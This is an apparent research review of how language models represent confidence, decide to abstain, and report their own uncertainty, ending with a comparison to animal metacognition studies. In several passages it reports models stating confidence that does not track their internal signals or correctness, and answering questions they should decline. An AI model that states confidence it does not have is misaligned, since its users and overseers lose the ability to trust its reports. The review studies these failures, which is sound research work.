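Removing the abstain option and rescaling the other probabilities leaves the best answer with a probability of about 73% in one group and 40% in the other, so the vector very likely contains a real difference in confidence between the answers. None of the 50 trials ended in an abstention or a wrong answer, so the vector doesn't simply contrast answering with abstaining, or right with wrong. But the experiment doesn't establish which part of the vector changed the behaviour.

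A cleaner test would apply the same vector to questions with no abstain option. The model's probabilities should become more concentrated on one answer if the vector raises confidence, but should barely change if it only affects readiness to abstain. Alternatively, researchers could build the vector only from trials without an abstain option and check whether it still changes how often the model abstains.

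### Telling the model when to abstain

In the last phase, each model was instructed to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to abstain if the estimate was below a stated threshold. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Higher thresholds produced more abstentions, and confidence from the first round still predicted whether a model would abstain. In GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold affected abstention about equally.

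The models didn't follow the instruction exactly. The last column of the table gives the stated threshold at which a model with 80% confidence would abstain half the time. For a model that followed the instruction exactly, this threshold would be 80%.

| Model | Abstentions without a stated threshold | Confidence at which it abstained half the time | Stated threshold at which it abstained half the time, given 80% confidence |
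|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |

All four models were too cautious at this level of confidence, GPT-4o by far the most. Under the original prompt, Gemma almost never abstained until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. How confidence translates into answering or abstaining therefore varies with the model and the prompt, even where confidence predicts the outcome.

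In this phase, the prompt included a threshold and an abstain option, and GPT-4o's probabilities for the real answers correlated with abstention at −0.91, compared with −0.69 for confidence from the first round. Kumaran and colleagues therefore treat these later probabilities as a product of the decision rather than a cause of it. The same concern applies to the vector in their steering experiment, which they built from probabilities measured with an abstain option present.

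### More in the activations than either measure shows

The team also asked each model to rate its first-round answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the rescaled probabilities. But they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after the team accounted for the probabilities, so whatever the ratings reflect seems to matter for abstention.

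The researchers looked for a common source by training probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered, in the round without an abstain option. The probes accounted for 58% of the variation in its rescaled confidence and 39% of the variation in its verbal ratings. Neither measure added much information beyond what was in the activations. Probes at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither. This signal therefore seems to come from comparing the options, unlike the familiarity signal, which appears as soon as the model reads a name.

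A probe trained on the activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below that of the model's own confidence. The part of the probe's signal that the two confidence measures didn't explain predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance. These results provide no evidence that the model has hidden knowledge of whether its answer is correct, but a probe this weak can't rule it out.

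However, the same activations did predict whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77 after accounting for both confidence measures. Controlling for the full set of option probabilities and the difficulty of the question barely lowered this. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the activations as a richer representation of confidence but leave open what the extra information is. It could equally reflect a tendency to be cautious about certain sets of options, which has little to do with how likely the answer is to be right. This possibility makes it harder to assume that steering changes only confidence.

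### Early pushes towards an answer and late corrections

Every question in those experiments had an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a question has none and the model should decline. It tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets. One includes questions that nobody can answer, such as ones about future events. In the other two, the model has to answer from a text that may not contain the necessary information.

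The researchers measured whether each model was inclined to answer or abstain before it wrote anything. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and took the highest score the model gave to any of them. They subtracted this from the highest score among all other tokens to get a margin, which is positive when the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

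The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive, meaning the model leaned towards answering, for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. The models also leaned towards abstaining on about 30% of the answerable questions.

Some of the 27% may be due to questionable labels. One question labeled unanswerable is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement could. The question is classified in the dataset as an open research problem, but many readers would find the reply reasonable.

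A token's score is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and its MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention, so the researchers could track how the margin built up across layers. Through the first 80% of the layers, the contributions favoured answering, whether or not the model eventually answered. When a model correctly declined, the remaining layers strongly favoured declining. When it wrongly answered, the contributions kept favouring answering until about 90% of the way through, and the later shift towards declining was too small to prevent the answer.

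Nguyen and colleagues identified the components responsible by giving every component a gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while adding a general pressure to open or close every gate. They classed a component as answer-promoting if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. These two groups form the commit-abstain circuit, which contains about 5% of the components in a typical model. In the first 60% of the layers, answer-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in every model, though in one model the ratio was only 1.4 to 1.

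These labels are misleading because the gates depend on whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes towards answering or abstaining. Suppose a component lowers the margin by 0.3 on answerable questions and by 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always favours abstaining, but this method would classify it as promoting answers. The paper gives the converse example, an "abstention" component that always pushes towards answering.

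This may explain why the models answered more often after the researchers removed the answer-promoting components. The removal switched 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. The models also became much worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Much of their ability to hold back answers appropriately had apparently depended on the removed components. The scoring could also have contributed to the increase in answers, because it counts any token outside the list of 17 as an answer, even if the damaged model is producing nonsense.

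The effects of amplifying the components match their labels more closely. Increasing the output of abstention-promoting components up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models wrongly answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which they wrongly abstained from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the answer-promoting components had the opposite effect. These changes altered how willing the models were to answer, but did not clearly improve their judgement about when to answer.

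The researchers then multiplied the outputs by as much as 1,000. Amplifying the answer-promoting components almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but wrongful answers remained common when they amplified the abstention-promoting ones. They conclude that the corrective signal is inherently too weak. At that strength, though, the amplified output overwhelms almost everything else in the model, so the layer-by-layer measurements are better evidence for the late correction.

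A small classifier trained on the separate contributions of the circuit's components was correct 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It also reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. The components therefore contain some information about whether a question has an answer, and the model loses this information when it adds their contributions. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples, so its success doesn't mean that the model could use this information unaided.

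### Monitoring without reliable control

Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is judging one's own performance, from control, which is acting on that judgement. The two studies suggest that a model can fail at control even when it has useful information. In the circuit study, many models answered even though their activations indicated that no answer was available. In the multiple-choice study, models with the same level of confidence abstained at very different rates.

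Only the multiple-choice study concerns a model's own knowledge. No one can answer a question about the future, and a careful reader can see when a passage lacks the necessary fact, so detecting either problem requires no information about the model's own memory. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the errors that self-monitoring would have to catch.

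Confidence appears to contribute to a broader readiness to abstain, which also depends on the prompt and on each model's training. There is strong evidence that confidence predicts abstention, but the evidence that it causes abstention is only suggestive, because the steering experiment changed readiness to abstain without isolating confidence.

### How often current models answer when they should abstain

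The models in these experiments are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The best recent comparison comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

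Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, answering 68% of the questions correctly, and has a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 gets about 22% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score at 54, gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Although Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, it is apparently far less likely to abstain when it doesn't have the answer.

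Progress has still been fast. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test first appeared. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 54 probably understates the improvement.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model monitors its knowledge well, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon might have a more accurate confidence signal than Fable 5.1, or it might require more confidence before it answers. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the declined questions Gemini 4 Carbon could have answered correctly.

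Developers' own figures can also be unstable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that on launch day, OpenAI changed its reported hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%. The same revision lowered the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of performance, and it kept revising the metric.

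## Whether stated confidence draws on the internal signals

In the multiple-choice abstention study, four chat models rated their confidence in their answers in words. These ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities did so fairly well. A rating such as "Almost certain" could still come from an internal estimate that loses detail when put into words. It could also be unrelated to any such estimate and just be the wording that usually follows a question about confidence.

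### How far ratings and probabilities diverge

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated and internal confidence in 30 open models. On eight classification tasks, each model picked an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to that option. When they averaged both measures over all the questions for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. On individual questions, it averaged only 0.135, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

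Ratings cluster near the top of the scale, which is part of the problem. If a model writes 9 or 10 for everything, its ratings can't reflect differences in confidence between answers, even if its activations do. Chat models' ratings were also worse calibrated than base models', with an average error of 0.29 compared with 0.19.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models with three response formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. If all three formats drew on the same estimate, they should rank the questions similarly, but the rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07.

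In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. Of the models' 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27% of those questions. The rating, the pass or both were therefore not straightforward reports of how likely the answer was to be right.

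### Working out confidence on request, or retrieving it

These correlations don't show how a model arrives at its rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested two hypotheses in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model computes nothing specific to confidence until asked for a rating, then works one out from the question and the answer. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model automatically evaluates its answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result, and retrieves it later.

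The layout of the prompt makes it possible to tell whether the model works out its confidence before it is asked for a rating or only on request. The prompt contains the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for choosing a rating, and a colon, after which the model writes the rating. A language model's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the line break can't reflect the later request for a rating. If the model works out its confidence only on request, the activations at the line break might carry information about the answer, but they should not carry a confidence estimate that researchers could raise or lower.

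Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The team showed the model its own earlier answers and told it to output only a rating. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, which is better than in many other studies.

The team first tested steering. They extracted directions that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence trials and added them at one position and one layer at a time. At the line break, this raised or lowered the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, the effect peaked in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the colon before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word.

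The team then used patching, which damages a computation and then repairs one part of it. They replaced every token of the answer with an average over 100 other trials, so the model could no longer assess what it had written, and its ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at only the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the lost confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the next token brought back almost none of it. Restoring the final colon in late layers brought back nearly all of it, but this result is much less informative because the model produces the rating directly from that position.

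In the third experiment, an ablation, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes whatever is specific to the current answer. This partly disrupted the ratings, but the same replacement one token later had no effect.

These results could all arise if the line break stored only the answer's content and the model judged that content later. The team therefore swapped activations between trials. When a trial with a high rating received the line-break activations from a trial with a low rating, its rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between trials with similar ratings. The swaps left the question and answer in the prompt unchanged, so something in the swapped activations carried the level of confidence.

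Finally, the team blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how information reaches the rating. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of trials, no more than a control. Blocking its attention to the line break also had no effect at first, possibly because the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in between could pass the information along. With a much shorter prompt and a scale from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect occurred in earlier layers. This order fits information flowing from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

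### How strong the case for retrieval is

The experiments make it very unlikely that the model works out its confidence from scratch when someone asks how sure it is. The swaps are the best evidence, because they moved a level of confidence from one trial to another. But restoring the line break recovered only part of the rating, and blocking it left about four in five ratings unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues accept that other mechanisms probably contribute, but regard retrieval as the dominant one in the settings they studied.

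Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer also tests only the last step. The model could do some of the evaluation at the instruction tokens, which come after the request has begun, and pass the result on. A mixed account is also possible, in which the model stores a rough judgement of the answer and turns it into a rating only on request.

The team repeated the main experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. The results were mostly similar, but in Magistral, ablating the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the reasoning text contained the same information. All three models tested are open and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the results are limited evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

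Some self-ratings seem to depend much more on the model's state when asked than on its state beforehand. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight chat models, and asked the models during conversations to rate themselves on each from 0 to 9. Where a rating and its probe were significantly and positively related, the probe's reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the rating, and its reading just after the question explained 13.6%. The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and an unrelated question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far.

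Steering along these emotional directions still changed the ratings in the expected way in 25 of 32 cases. A steering effect alone therefore doesn't show that a rating reflects a state that existed before the model was asked for it. The confidence experiments are stronger on this point because the researchers intervened at a token before the request.

### What the model stores after answering

The stored signal carries information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on those probabilities together accounted for 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break accounted for 38%. They conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

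In the same experiments, the extra variation in the ratings did not make them a better guide to correctness than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the ratings at 0.71.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by the lead researcher, took the confidence ratings that four models gave on two multiple-choice tests and removed the part that their answer probabilities could predict. The remainder separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49), but it still predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it (median AUROC 0.64).

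The activations showed the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the position just after the answer predicted whether the model would later withdraw that answer with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet seen any mention of this option. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. Kumaran argues that stated confidence is a partial report of the model's readiness to commit to an answer, and only loosely a report of how likely the answer is to be right.

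That interpretation fits the data well, but the later decision is also the model's response to a question about its own answer. Two judgements of the same answer by the same model could easily agree with each other more than with the facts. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) independently supports the interpretation. It traced the components that inflate stated confidence in several chat models and found that they responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

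Stated confidence thus seems to draw on an internal state that exists before the model is asked for its confidence. This state overlaps with the probabilities that track correctness, but most of the information it adds to them is about something other than correctness.

### Perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. They studied base and chat versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

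For accuracy, they gave the model a prompt that asked only for an answer, and trained a probe to predict how often the model got the question right in 50 attempts. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, a single direction tracked this success rate with a correlation of 0.80. For stated confidence, they used a different prompt, which told the model not to solve the problem but only to rate its chance of solving it. A second probe predicted this rating from the activations. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer.

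The geometry doesn't establish that the ratings are unrelated to accuracy. Suppose a model's activations consisted of two numbers, and four questions produced (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The horizontal and vertical directions are perpendicular, but for each question they give the same reading. The relation between two signals depends on how the activations vary between questions as well as on the angle between the directions. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. This is stronger evidence that the directions are separate, but it doesn't rule out a relation between the ratings and accuracy.

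The two groups also measured different things. Miao and Ungar read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had answered, so they could not have captured an evaluation of a finished answer. Kumaran and colleagues looked for the source of the confidence rating after the answer, and did not claim that this source tracks accuracy closely. A model could accurately retrieve a stored evaluation and still be overconfident because the evaluation is poor.

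Differences in models and timing can't fully explain why the results differ. In Gemma 4 31B, the directions for correctness and for the later decision to stand by an answer were also nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.01), even though the researcher measured both after the answer. The results are compatible if models store and later retrieve an evaluation that contains only part of the available information about accuracy.

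Miao and Ungar also found that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63, when a prompt asked for a rating followed by a solution. When the prompt asked only for the rating, the cosine reached +0.26. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The difference may have more to do with how the model reads the two prompts.

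Their steering results are clearer. Steering the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with a direction from the base version lowered its average stated confidence from 88% to 11%, so some of the machinery for stating confidence exists before chat training. But the base model could have learned this direction from ordinary text, which contains many examples of people saying how sure they are. The result therefore doesn't show that stated confidence has the same independent origin as calibrated probabilities.

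Miao and Ungar also used their accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the rating on each maths problem. This cut the calibration error from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 7B. The improvement shows that the activations contain useful information, but the models' own ratings had failed to draw on it, and the researchers' probe had to supply the link.

### Whether activations contain more than a model states

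If a model's stated confidence leaves out information held in its activations, a probe trained on those activations should predict its mistakes better than its confidence ratings do. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) found this in five open chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kale asked for a confidence rating before and after each answer, and trained probes on the activations at both points to predict whether the answer was right. The probes outperformed the ratings by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUROC on factual, mathematical and logical questions.

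Both the ratings and the probes were generally better after the answer than before it. Kale also trained a predictor on pre-answer activations to imitate the post-answer probe. On factual questions, its AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary pre-answer probe and 0.756 for the post-answer probe. Much of what a probe can read after an answer can therefore be predicted beforehand, at least for factual recall. These predictors transferred poorly between domains, such as from factual questions to maths.

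Other studies compared activations with something other than stated confidence. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty labelled science questions to find a direction that separates right from wrong answers in the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On new questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. That test supplied the candidate answers. When the team used such a direction to choose among a model's own answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3%, no better than the 36.0% from the model's default answers. They attribute this result to the different format of those answers.

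*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a harder baseline, measuring what activations add to a detector that already combines signals from the output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with prompt features such as the question's category.

| Study | What the activations had to beat | Improvement in predicting correctness |
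|---|---|---|
| Kale | Confidence stated after the answer | 0.07 to 0.15 AUROC |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.115 AUROC |
| *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* | Combined signals from the output | 0.002 to 0.06 AUROC |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | Features of the prompt | At most 3 percentage points of accuracy, and a loss on obscure items |

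How much activations improve error prediction depends heavily on the baseline. Activations contain clearly more information about errors than a model's words do, and they can also beat a single probability score that is only slightly better than chance. They add much less to a good combination of output signals, or to the information already available from the question. Much of the gap in Kale's results may therefore exist because stated confidence predicts errors poorly.

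Probes also have an unfair advantage over ratings. Kale trained each probe on about a thousand questions, with the model's answers labelled right or wrong, whereas the model received no such feedback before rating its confidence. A probe can use the labels to learn which kinds of question the model tends to fail, even if the model never estimates its own accuracy.

Ghosh and colleagues checked for this with a classifier that used only the words of the question. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another. For factual questions, the probes became informative after only about 7% of the layers on average, but at that depth the word-based classifier matched or beat them in 9 of 11 comparisons. The best probe from deeper layers beat the classifier in all 11, although choosing the best of 21 depths inflates the probe's score.

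There is a theoretical reason to expect probes for correctness to have limited success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that whether to decline or invent an answer is the model's own decision, so its activations must contain that decision by the time it acts. Correctness also depends on the world, and a model may not represent it. This explains why, in Gemma 4 31B, the later decision was much easier to read than the correctness of the answer.

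### Training a model to report its own state

Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to connect its internal confidence with what it says about that confidence, so developers might try to teach the connection directly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it answers a question when sampled repeatedly. The planned experiment failed, and only a variant devised afterwards had some success.

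*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Training changed the model's stated confidence by different amounts on different examples, and the model's activations predicted the size of the change. The training therefore taught the model more than a format. But this result doesn't show that the activations predict whether an answer is right.

Even perfectly calibrated ratings may not draw on a model's internal confidence. Suppose a model is good at geography and bad at the history of chess, and a developer trains it to state 90% on questions it usually gets right and 30% on those it usually gets wrong. The model could learn to write 90% whenever a question mentions a country. Its ratings would be accurate on ordinary questions but would not depend on its internal confidence. This is causal bypass, in which a report depends on something correlated with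 an internal state rather than on the state itself.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed the problem with quantities simpler than confidence in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report the activation of a particular neuron, the attention from one token to another, or whether an autoencoder feature was active. They could measure the true value of each quantity exactly and replace it with a different one.

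After ordinary fine-tuning on correct values, the reports closely matched the natural values in new text. But when the researchers replaced the values, the reports often didn't follow the new ones, especially for signals in late layers and at earlier tokens, where they were no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to predict the value from the surrounding text. The reports did track the new values for some signals in early layers near the end of the text, with correlations of up to 0.86.

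The remedy was to include replacements in the training. On some examples the researchers set the signal to a random value and required the model to report that value, which nothing in the text could reveal. The combined loss was

L = w × L_natural + (1 − w) × L_replaced + β × L_drift,

where w sets the balance between natural and replaced values, and the last term penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. Models trained this way followed replaced values much better, with the largest gains in the middle layers, and they still reported natural values well. They also coped better with unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. This makes sense, because a correlation in English text may not hold in Bengali, whereas the signal itself is still there to read.

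The method is promising but still far from producing honest reports of confidence. A model trained to report on some neurons or layers could not report on others without more training. Its reports on neurons were numbers from an extra output the researchers had added to the model, not statements in words. Confidence also has no single location in the model where researchers can set it to exactly 40%. They could instead steer the model's confidence before it answers, measure the resulting answer probabilities, and train the model to state them.

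Accurate self-reports can also emerge without training to report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices on behalf of fictitious characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Hidden numerical weights on features such as noise and price determined the right choices, and the model was not trained to describe these weights. Partway through training, its choices followed the weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it described when asked matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

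In the later version, the information about preferences appeared five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for the parts of the model that produce descriptions to use it. The team then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for describing. The two sets overlapped much more in the models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. The same measurement could show whether a model's confidence ratings and its decisions to abstain depend on the same components. Confirming that a shared component carries confidence would still require an intervention.

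### Saying "I don't know" and reporting ignorance

Features for familiar names clearly affect whether a model declines to answer. It is less clear whether they also affect its answer to "Do you know who Michael Batkin is?" In the closest test, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, and steering with the entity features slightly shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No".

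This is weak evidence of some influence. The model favoured "Yes" even for names it didn't know, so the familiarity signal had little control over its answers. The unknown-entity direction also interferes with recall, so the model might have moved towards "No" only because it could no longer retrieve anything about the name, without using the familiarity signal itself. Removing the unknown-entity direction and asking the same question would be more informative, as it was for refusals.

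An "I don't know" that the signal triggers is different from a report about the signal, even if the words are identical. A person who flinches at a loud noise reveals having heard it, but someone who says "I heard a bang" can usually also say how loud it was, or whether it came before the phone rang. When Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to name Batkin's sport, the features for unfamiliar names help produce the refusal, but the circuit could do this even if the model couldn't use the signal in any other statement.

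If a model can report its familiarity with a name, the same signal should guide its answers to differently worded questions. These should include forced choices, such as which of two players the model could say more about. They should also include questions about known names, where the accurate answer is "Yes" and a general increase in caution would make the model answer wrongly.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) comes closest to this kind of test for uncertainty in general. In Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, the researchers found features that override the model's default confident wording and produce hedges. Changing this set of features also affected how often the model abstained and the numerical confidence it gave, and the effects carried over to other languages and another dataset. But the researchers selected the features for their link to hedging words, so the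 features may control how cautious the wording is rather than carry an estimate of the model's knowledge.

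## Whether acting on one's own uncertainty counts as introspection

When Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, features that activate for unfamiliar names help cause the refusal. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether similar behaviour in animals, such as a monkey skipping a test it would have failed, amounts to introspection. Animals are a useful comparison because they can't be copying human descriptions of doubt.

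### Animals that decline difficult tests

In 2001, the psychologist Robert Hampton tested whether rhesus monkeys can tell when they have forgotten something. His 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, compares this experiment with others and considers what else could explain the results.

Hampton showed monkeys an image and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick out the same image. He lengthened the delay until their accuracy was between chance and perfect. On some trials, a monkey could decline the test after the delay, before seeing it. On other trials, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining always earned a less desirable one.

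Comparing the compulsory tests with the ones the monkeys chose to take shows whether they tended to decline when they had forgotten. Suppose a monkey remembers the image on half of the trials and otherwise guesses among four images. It would get 62.5% of the compulsory tests right. If it declined tests at random, it would have the same accuracy on the ones it took, but if it declined whenever it had forgotten, it would get them all right. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the compulsory ones, so whatever guided their choices was correlated with whether they remembered the image.

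Hampton also manipulated the monkeys' memory directly. On some trials he showed no image at the start, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer delays.

Foote and Crystal ran a similar experiment with rats in 2007. The rats heard a noise and had to classify its duration as short or long, but they could decline the test on some trials. As Crystal (2019) recounts, a correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none and declining earned three. The rats declined more often as the durations became harder to classify. Their accuracy also fell as the task got harder, but it fell further when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

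The rats may have declined tests to avoid risk, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A rat that guesses between two answers is right half the time and earns three pellets on average, the same as it gets for declining. Declining even the hardest tests therefore brought no extra food on average and only made the reward certain.

### Explanations that need no self-monitoring

The earliest study of this kind, published in 1995, tested a dolphin. The dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. A third paddle let it swap the current tone for an easy one. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 Hz, which it often got wrong.

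A simple learning rule could produce the same behaviour. Suppose that pressing the "lower" paddle has earned a reward 95% of the time for a tone of 1,300 Hz and 55% of the time for one of 2,080 Hz, and that declining, which brings an easy tone and a reward after a short wait, is worth 70% of an immediate reward. An animal that chooses the response with the highest average reward for each tone will answer at 1,300 Hz and decline at 2,080 Hz. It only needs to recognise the tone and remember its past rewards. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews associative explanations like this one, which the psychologist Mike Le Pelley and others have raised.

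The same worry applies to language models, which could decline questions because they look like ones assistants usually decline, just as the dolphin could decline tones in a certain range. Hampton ruled out this explanation for his monkeys by using new images every day and including trials with no image to remember. The closest counterpart in language models is the finding that familiarity signals for the same Polish names grew stronger in models trained further on Polish text.

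Animals might also respond to their own behaviour. They often hesitate when they don't know an answer, and could learn to decline whenever they notice themselves hesitating. Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before they saw it, so they had no chance to hesitate over it. A language model can read its own output, so a confidence rating that follows a rambling answer might reflect the rambling.

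Another explanation, which Hampton calls response competition, is especially relevant to language models. If an animal has the options to answer and to decline available at the same time, it may decline because no answer attracts it strongly. For example, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images in sequence, then asked which of two had come first. When the two images had appeared close together, the monkeys made more mistakes and were more likely to decline the test. But both options were available at the same time, so response competition could explain the result.

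In the multiple-choice abstention experiments, abstaining likewise competed directly with four answers. If none of the answers has much support, the model can abstain even if no part of the network represents low confidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal circuit is similar, since the model refuses by default and answers only when something suppresses the refusal.

Hampton's solution was to put the decision before the test. Researchers could do the same with a language model by making it commit to answering or passing before it sees the options. Gemma 3 27B might do badly at this, because its activations at the end of the question didn't predict its later confidence in the options. P(IK), the trained prediction of whether a model will answer correctly, is closer to Hampton's design because it depends only on the question.

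The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that an animal may respond to something internal, but denies that this requires metacognition. As Subias and colleagues summarize it, he and a co-author suggest that animals in these experiments assess the risk of each choice, or act on feelings such as anxiety and curiosity. Ignorance may cause the anxiety, but the animal can avoid whatever makes it anxious without being aware that it is ignorant. In this first-order explanation, the animal represents the situation and its prospects but not its own mental states.

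### How well these explanations hold up

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the behaviour of nonhuman primates. Some animals still declined to answer at the right times when researchers gave them new tasks, or withheld feedback until the end of a series of trials. In other experiments, rhesus monkeys bet on answers they had already given, before learning the result. They bet more after right answers than after wrong ones. Response competition can't explain this, because the monkeys answered and bet at different times. But they might have based their bets on how slowly they had answered.

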